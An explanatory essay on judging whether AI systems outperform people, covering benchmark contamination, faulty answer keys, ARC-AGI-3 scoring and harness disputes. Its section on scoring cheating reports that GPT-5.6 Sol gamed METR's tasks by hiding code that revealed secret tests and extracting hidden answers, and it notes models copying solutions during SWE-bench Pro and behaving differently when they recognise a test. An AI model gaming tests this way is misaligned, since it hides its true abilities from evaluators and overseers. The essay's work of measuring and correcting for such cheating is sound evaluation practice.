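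If the old questions are shorter than the new ones used for comparison, a detector may learn to recognise length instead of memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore proposes first checking whether such irrelevant differences are enough to tell the two sets apart. If they do no better than chance, a difference in the model's responses is stronger evidence of memorisation. The paper also proposes testing OLMo, a model whose training data is public, so that researchers can check any finding of contamination against that data.

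### Two experiments with school mathematics

GSM8K is a public benchmark of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, with 1,319 questions in its test set. To test whether models had memorised it, researchers commissioned 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k. They matched the two sets on the share of people who could solve the problems, the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.

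Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families showed gaps at different model sizes. The leading models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

On tests of this size, if a model's true score on both is 80%, chance alone will usually produce a difference of up to about three points, so a two-point gap could easily be noise but an eight-point gap is hard to dismiss. *Excess Separability* points out that even a larger gap can have causes other than memorisation. GSM1k might be harder in a way its makers didn't account for, or models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions. The correlation supports memorisation but doesn't rule out either alternative.

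*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* avoids the matching problem by contaminating models deliberately. The researchers prepare a clean version of each of three open models, then train it further on 1,840 general examples mixed with 660 GSM8K test questions. They keep the other 659 test questions out of training. They repeat this with paraphrased questions to study contamination that a model can't exploit through verbatim memorisation.

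Researchers who know which questions leaked can compare a contaminated model's scores on the leaked and unleaked halves of the test, and compare both with the scores of a clean version of the model. Suppose the clean version scores 60% on both halves, and the contaminated one scores 90% on the leaked half and 62% on the other. The leak then added about 28 points. If a repair reduced both of the contaminated model's scores to 50%, the gap would disappear, but the model would be worse than the clean version. Someone who saw only that the gap was gone might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

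The experiment can show how well a detection method works when the right answer is known, which GSM1k could not do, but it can't establish how much contamination a commercial model has.

### What the audits found

Three audits in 2026 changed how people should read some of the best-known AI scores. The percentages in the headlines are easy to misread because OpenAI's first audit covered only part of the benchmark.

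| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | Tasks with serious faults | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 of 138 audited | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified was meant to repair an earlier test. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 of its tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The rate for all 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with.

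In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

A programmer who solved every sound task but none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

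OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

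*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, their figure falls from 34% to about 25%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound ones can score at most 70%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least ten points from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from lenient tests, and some from remembering or guessing the hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

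Most of FrontierMath's problems were private, but many contained errors. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem and then rechecked a random sample, which suggested that about one in 20 had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The 12 June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so the first reviewers probably couldn't work through every solution independently.

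The errors also affected conclusions about what AI couldn't do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had allowed for errors in 10% of problems and concluded that another 20% were likely out of reach. But 42% of problems had errors, so some of that 20% may have seemed out of reach because the answer key was wrong.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that model rankings stayed similar after the revision but scores rose across the board. In the most dramatic example, from Digital Applied, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the revision and 72.5% after it. The two figures come from different reports, so their conditions may not match. The errors can't quite explain the whole rise. The revision corrected 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had originally missed all 19 and then got all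 12 corrected problems right, its score would have risen only to about 69%.

### How wrong answers can hide superhuman performance

Wrong answer keys limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 90%, while a contaminated system that has memorised the keys, including the wrong ones, will score 100%.

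Errors in the answer key can also reverse a comparison with people. Suppose the key to a 100-question exam is wrong on ten questions because its author made a mistake that experts often make too. The system answers all ten correctly, along with 85 of the other 90. The expert answers 80 of the other 90 correctly, makes the author's mistake on eight of the ten, and gets the remaining two right. Under the faulty key, the expert scores 88 and the system 85, but under a correct key the expert would score 82 and the system 95.

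| | Correct answers | Score with the faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| System | 95 | 85 |
| Expert | 82 | 88 |

The system is 13 points better than the expert but appears three points worse. This problem is most likely to matter for claims about superhuman ability, because the system loses marks on questions it can answer better than the people who wrote the test.

Testers can't assume that a strong system is right whenever it disagrees with the answer key. The audit has to include questions that the system passed, because reviewing only its failures would tend to raise its score and leave undeserved passes in place. Reviewers should also reach their own answers before they see the system's. OpenAI's engineers did something similar on SWE-bench Pro, judging each task before they looked at the automated analysis. Where possible, testers should use tasks with answers that a program can check, such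 as formal proofs.

After correcting the answer key, the tester has to rescore the human answers as well as the models'. Digital Applied notes that teams in a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 19% on 23 FrontierMath problems, while the best models now score about 87% on the easier tiers. Models are probably well ahead, but the human average was calculated before the corrections and may be too low. A fair comparison would score people and models on the same 23 problems with the corrected answers.

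## Test in unfamiliar environments

A secret test with a perfect answer key can still favour the side that has practised that kind of question. This matters little if the claim covers only listed domains, but a claim of general superiority also covers tasks nobody thought to list. To test that part, the tester has to give both sides a task neither has prepared for and see which learns it better.

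"Unfamiliar" can mean at least four things. For someone who plays chess, they might look like this:

- New items would be positions she has never seen.
- New rules would be a version of chess in which captured pieces change sides.
- A new goal would be to lose all her pieces first, with nobody telling her so.
- A new kind of task would be something that isn't a board game at all, such as bargaining over the price of a carpet.

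New questions alone make a weak test. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) recounts how Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program in 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Nobody would call the program intelligent, but it could handle new questions because it was specialised for the usual kinds.

### The anytime intelligence test

The Legg–Hutter measure covers unfamiliar tasks in theory because it includes every computable environment, but nobody can calculate it. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a related test for any person, animal or machine. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

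The examinee gets no explanation. It sees something, acts, and receives a reward between −1 and 1, and it has to work out from the rewards what to do. In one example, two objects called Good and Evil move around a 9 × 9 grid in repeating patterns. The reward is 1/(g + 1) − 1/(e + 1), where g and e are the examinee's distances from Good and Evil. Standing on Good with Evil five cells away earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

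Every environment has to meet two conditions. Random play must average zero, so that a fast but stupid examinee gains nothing by pressing buttons. And the examinee's choices must always be able to affect later rewards, so that one early mistake can't decide everything. The test then runs as a loop:

1. Begin at the lowest complexity, with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of the current complexity that the examinee has not met before, and let it act until the slot ends.
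3. Work out the average reward, r, and multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2. Success therefore leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
4. Lengthen the time slot by half and go back to step 2.
5. When the test stops, average the rewards from all the environments.

The growing time slot makes one test suitable for examinees of very different speeds, but the early rounds still count toward the average. An hour is enough for 52 complete rounds, and the first 35 last less than a second each. A person who needs a second to act would score zero in those 35, so even perfect play in the other 17 would give her an average of only about 0.33. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore also define a version that counts interactions instead of time. They suggest running both, because an examinee that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably intelligent but slow. For the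 across-the-board claim, the version that counts interactions is fairer, with speed reported separately.

In the first trial, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared people with classical AI algorithms on a simplified version of the test. Both did the same exercises through different interfaces and, disappointingly, people did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, rather than that the algorithms were as intelligent as people. They point out that it didn't adapt to the examinee, used simple patterns from a narrow class of environments, and had no social component.

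That is probably right, but finding the faults after seeing the result is an awkward way to reach a verdict. A tester can avoid this by registering a check in advance, such as a rule that the test is invalid if a simple algorithm does as well as people. The trial also shows that an environment can be new to everyone and still require little thought.

### How ARC-AGI-3 makes its games unfamiliar

ARC Prize set up a small game studio where developers made the ARC-AGI-3 games by hand. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game but include at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt tells models that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

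According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the games draw only on basic physics, such as falling and bouncing, and the innate concepts that Chollet wanted fair tests to assume. The games must not use letters, numbers, pictures of flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". These rules limit the advantage a model gains from training on most of the internet.

Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check this, the designers ask whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game needs a program of 400 lines. If a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both, the games share too much logic and are probably not distinct enough. The check can miss overlap, because failing to find a short shared program doesn't prove that none exists. It also compares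 the games only with one another, not with a model's training data.

A second check tests whether a player could win by luck. A program explores the states that a player can reach in a level, merges identical ones into a map, and estimates how often random moves would win. The limit is one random win in 10,000 tries. The first level of each game is exempt because it is a tutorial and is meant to be easy. In the paper's example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

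One concern was that a system might succeed by luck. In a 2025 preview competition, the top two entries both tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

The finished benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and ARC Prize guards the other half more closely for its competition. A high score on the public games proves very little, because ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human solutions.

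### Working out a score

The scale is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system may think for as long as it likes between them. For each completed level, the score compares the human baseline h, the median action count of the people who finished that level, with the system's count a:

Level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The total score is the average of the game scores.

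The original paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its equation caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026) and *Schema* (2026), two papers that evaluate systems on the public games, use the same formula as the current documentation.

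Here is a game with five levels and invented action counts:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | (h/a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying each level score by its weight and adding the results gives 9.24. The weights sum to 15, so the game score is 9.24/15, or 61.6%. With the paper's equation, level 1 would count as 1.32 and the game score would be 62.8%.

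A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. If the system had scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels and never finished the fifth, its weighted average would be 76.7%. But those four levels carry only 10 of the 15 units of weight, so the cap would reduce its score to 66.7%.

Under these rules, a system can score 100% even if it falls short of the baseline on a level, although ARC Prize has written that 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. A system that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels here could take 71 actions on the last, against a baseline of 60, and still get 100% for the game.

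Another problem is that ARC Prize, to save money, stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. Players have to complete the levels in order, so the system also loses every later level. In a game with five levels, a system that would have needed six times the baseline to grasp the rules on level 2 also loses levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight. The real public games have six to ten levels, so the loss there could be larger. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, but that's true of the level where the system is stopped, on which it could still have earned at most 4%, and not of the levels after it.

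### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize uses the private games and a common "Standard harness", which lets a model carry forward its own notes, to compare models from different companies. The best scores rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5, and the September figure comes from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations.

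ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists the new human baseline, the higher cap and new versions of 15 public games under 14 April. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing scores from before and after that date mixes the effects of better systems, different games and different scoring. This matters for small differences on the public games, but it can't explain a 62-point rise on the private ones, because the scoring change added only about half a point.

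A model can score 30% by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or by playing 30% of the games perfectly and making no progress in the rest. ARC Prize found that leading models are closer to the second pattern. Once they have worked out a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. The score therefore mainly measures how often a model works out the game.

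Astra's score of 62.7% is well below the baseline but may already be better than a typical person's, since OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games. If so, the result would support the claim that Astra outperforms average adults in this domain, but not that it outperforms the people who finish each level. A direct comparison would require the average human score on the private games.

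The Standard harness run was also expensive, at $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. RHAE doesn't include cost because it measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computing. A claim that sets a limit on cost could therefore fail on the same result.

It's unclear how unfamiliar the games still were to AI systems by September. The people in the human study started with no knowledge of this kind of game, but developers had 25 public examples to study. Players and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards on those examples by the time ARC Prize published its human data. A company could also train a model on similar games it invented, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from such practice. The private games use a wider range of mechanics, so that practice would help only a system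 that can apply what it has learned to new games. To use the distinction from the chess example, the rules and goals were still new, but the kind of task was probably familiar.

It is also unclear which ability the games test. The designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models can read the frames well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that the results depend on perception rather than planning. If so, a low score may partly reflect the difficulty of finding shapes in a grid of numbers, when people are shown a picture instead. The same paper reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where a system has one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. Those limits make the score a poor comparison with Astra.

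### What Astra's replays showed

ARC Prize examined the notes Astra used to keep track of each game. Astra wrote them in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which steps remained. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another game, a single line gave the turn number, Astra's position and the direction it was facing, and noted that it was carrying nothing. Other models keep similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

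Astra wrote its own tools for each game when a different harness let it run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding paths, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. People in the human study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

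This is good evidence that Astra builds and tests explicit models of a game's rules, at least in the games that ARC Prize describes. But all three games are public, so Astra may have seen them or discussions of them before. The private replays would be better evidence, but publishing them would spoil the games.

The action counts are harder to dismiss. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it reported that this expectation was wrong.

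It still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it held this position before Astra's result. The games have a narrow format. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each has a fixed goal that a player either reaches or doesn't. Someone starting a business faces none of these conditions. Customers may react differently to the same offer on different days, and nobody can say in advance what counts as success.

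The conclusion that Astra learns unfamiliar things better than people therefore holds, at most, for puzzles of this sort. Researchers could test whether it holds more widely by relaxing the conditions one at a time, for example with games in which actions sometimes fail or goals conflict.

### Other newly made games

Handmade games are slow to produce, and each test on a commercial model risks leaking them, so some researchers use a program to generate the levels. *Witness* (2026) is a set of interactive puzzle games in which every level comes from a seed, a number that determines what the program builds. A tester can use new seeds for every evaluation. The benchmark gives each model 85 test runs across five seeds. Each game has up to 20 levels, but the headline score covers only the first five levels.

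*Witness* uses RHAE but also stores the smallest number of steps that could solve each level, which makes it possible to measure how far a system is ahead of people. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 steps, a typical person needs 40 and a system needs 25. Compared with the shortest solution, the person scores 25% and the system 64%. Ordinary RHAE would give the system 115% whether it needed 25 steps or 35. However, 100% may be out of reach for anyone under the *Witness* method, because the shortest solution assumes that the player already knows the rules.

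AGI Maze is a benchmark with 106 targets, each with a limit on the number of steps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) scores it with an imitation of RHAE that replaces the human baseline with 70% of the step limit. If the limit is 100 steps, a system that needs 70 scores 100% and one that needs all 100 scores 49%. The 70% figure was chosen after a look at some playthroughs by the benchmark's own team, and the paper states that it isn't a calibrated human baseline. A perfect score on AGI Maze therefore can't show that a system learns as fast as people, even though it looks like a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

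Turn Bench, the set of strategy games that five people found trivial, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. ARC-AGI-3 is by far the strongest of these tests for comparing machines with people, mainly because ARC Prize paid hundreds of strangers to play. A tester who wanted to use generated games for this comparison would have to recruit people and give them the same seeds as the AI systems.

Generated levels are also less novel, because new seeds give new items but the rules behind them may stay the same. A developer with access to the generator can also produce unlimited practice levels. One compromise is to have people write new rules for each round of testing and let a program generate many levels from them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) favours a suite of general tests, each emphasising a different aspect of intelligence. Such a suite would also be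 harder to prepare for.

### Are the tests chosen because machines fail them?

On the forum LessWrong, momom2 dismissed the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint is partly right, because the way ARC Prize selected its games guaranteed that humans would score 100%. momom2 is also right that the scale hides superhuman performance. A system gets the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and it scores no higher if it uses half as many. ARC Prize had to use the raw action counts to show how far ahead Astra was.

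momom2 goes too far in calling the score close to a yes-or-no measure of matching the best human. The baseline is now the median successful player, and a system that takes one and a half times as many actions still gets 44%.

The broader suspicion is that whenever machines master one test, somebody looks for another that they fail. ARC Prize more or less agrees. It says its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and that new versions are necessary because the gap moves. Early AI tests also influenced the design of ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3's published rules for admitting a game concern human players and random play. They don't require leading models to fail, whereas Humanity's Last Exam did.

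The right way to test a claim that a system outperforms people in every domain is to look for one where it loses, and the critic's reason for choosing that domain doesn't matter. But if the claim is that the system outperforms people in nine domains out of ten, a domain picked because machines were bad at it can't be used to estimate the share of domains where the system wins.

If designers find it harder and harder to invent games that ordinary people learn faster than machines, that would support the general claim better than a high score on any one game. ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% within six months. Designers would also have to publish the ideas they dropped because models already did well, so that others could judge how hard they had looked.

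ARC Prize is looking for its next test, and said in September that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. It gave no design or date. Either would be a large change for the series. Members of the public can learn a puzzle game in ten minutes, but most can't improve an AI system, so a test of self-improvement would have to compare AI systems with researchers.

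## Decide what counts as the system under test

A language model can't take a test without a harness, so a score applies to the model together with its harness, tools, settings and budget. The across-the-board claim has to hold for one such combination. Suppose a model beats mathematicians when it can run code for a week at $5,000 a problem, and beats customer-service staff when it replies within two seconds for a cent. These are two different systems, and neither has been shown to beat both groups, since the first would be too slow for telephone calls and the second might lose badly to the mathematicians.

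### The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness

ARC Prize at first gave every model the same bare interface. In *ARC-AGI-3*, models get no tools, but they can leave themselves notes because the prompt tells them that their entire reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize compared this to a person walking into its testing centre without any coaching. It also argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task.

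GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra, scored only 7.8% under these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI examined its attempts and blamed two features of the harness. First, after every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning that Sol writes before replying. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol also lost its early moves.

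OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's post gives only the combined effect on the score, so it's unclear how much each setting contributed.

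ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If ARC Prize did use the older type, the common interface suited some models better than others.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on 55 private games. The Standard harness was the bare interface, while the Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize published the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts:

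| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

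The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so most of that gain probably came from better handling of the game's history. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be chance, because ARC Prize runs each combination only once.

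Scores from the Standard harness show how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while scores from the Provider Adapter harness show how well a model plays using the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both and labels them.

OpenAI has the better argument for a comparison with people, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves. A player who works out on move 10 that the red blocks are walls still knows it on move 11, and remembers why. OpenAI's settings also contain nothing about these games and are available to any developer who uses its models. Chollet seems to accept such settings. According to the website Noqta, he would allow general-purpose settings that are open to all users and prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

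ARC Prize has the better argument when the question is which company's model is stronger, because different memory features could explain a difference in scores. The choice of harness can even reverse the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% there and 100% with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's own features.

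Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that after Astra's launch many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

### Harnesses built for particular games

A harness can also contain a strategy for the test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but in another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

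Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness helped enormously with one and not at all with the other. This example doesn't quite support ARC Prize's conclusion that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. Because a harness may not add the same amount everywhere, a tester has to measure its effect over the whole set.

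Small changes to a harness can also affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, adding an instruction to stop and report difficulties raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. When the model stopped, a script sent it a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, but no advice about the game. In a second experiment, a script restarted lost games, which the model could already do itself. That closed about 34–60% of the gap between this general agent and one organised specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Both the improved general agent and the specialised agent cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from extra computing.

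Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the most striking claim for a harness. It compares the 99.95% that Claude Opus 5 scored with tools for searching files and running code with the model's official 30.16%. The official score comes from private games, whereas Strands almost certainly used the public set. Strands doesn't specify which set the agent played, but mentions that it wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games". The public set has 25 games, a count also given by Bedi (2026) in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, while the two private sets have 55 each.

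The comparison changes both the harness and the games, so the 70-point difference can't measure what the harness added. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because it can't rule out that developers used those games in their work. The Strands result is still decent evidence that Opus 5 can finish all the public games when it has a full record of each game and can write code.

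It is also unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's Standard scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% officially, fit the paper's description. If the policy is right, the average person might score more than the estimated 48% on the private games, and Astra's lead, based on its score of 62.7%, might be smaller than it seems or might not exist.

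Developers often move ideas from a harness into a model. ARC Prize gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps. This began as software around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. A tester doesn't have to decide where the model ends and the harness begins, as long as both stay the same throughout the test. NVIDIA, for example, describes its 100% on ARC-AGI-3 as a result for Opus 5 within a complete agent system.

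### What to fix and report

Before the first test, the tester should fix these things for every domain and publish them with the scores:

- The exact model version, its safeguards and its reasoning effort. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra raised Sol's score on one benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy.
- The harness, including every prompt, what the model remembers, and what happens when the conversation grows too long.
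- The tools. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off unless it declares otherwise, and is particularly wary of web search because it could leak private games.
- The number of attempts, and whether the score is the average, the best or the only one.
- The computing used and its cost, with the date of the price list. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, yet all 12 of the Astra runs in the table cost more. A limit that testers don't enforce tells readers nothing about what a system can do within it.
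- The time allowed and the time used.
- Human help during the test, such as giving a hint, restarting a stuck program or choosing between two answers.

The tester can't adjust the list after seeing a bad result in one domain. If Astra needs a code interpreter to win at mathematics, it must also keep the interpreter for negotiation, with the same rules about cost. A system may choose when to use a tool, since that choice is part of what it can do.

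The tester should also keep a record of corrections. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that OpenAI changed five results after publishing Astra's launch post. Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, when the model, harness and marking may all still be changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would take almost no effort.

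### How to score cheating

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

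There are three simple ways to score such attempts. Suppose a system honestly solves 40 tasks out of 100, honestly fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tester discards those 30 tasks. For Sol, the choice made a much bigger difference:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
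| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The figures are uncertain partly because, according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer. Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is treated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol is behind it on the first rule and may be far ahead on the last.

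Counting cheating as failure, METR's normal practice, is the best rule for the main score, because someone who wants working software gets nothing useful from a program that passes its tests by cheating. But this rule may understate the system's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because in Sol's case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

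Closing the loophole and rerunning the task with a new copy of the system is better still. The tester should also report the original result and how they looked for cheating, since any undetected attempt will count as a success. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to settle them in advance. The same rules should apply to the human participants.

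A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Readers should also know who could block the report. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

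### Results from different systems

OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model, not Astra, so even a correct proof would not count as a result for Astra. Pooling several models' results can make the across-the-board claim appear true when it is false of each model. Suppose model A beats people at mathematics and software repair but loses at negotiation, while model B does the opposite. It would be loosely accurate to say that OpenAI's models beat people in all three domains, but neither model does so alone. To claim all three domains for one system, OpenAI would have to combine the models before the test.

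It's easy to make the same mistake with a single model by combining results from different set-ups. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter at high effort. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The tools it wrote for each game come from a third set-up. The mistake does little harm here because 98.6% is also an excellent score, but a tester should report the score and the action count from the same run.

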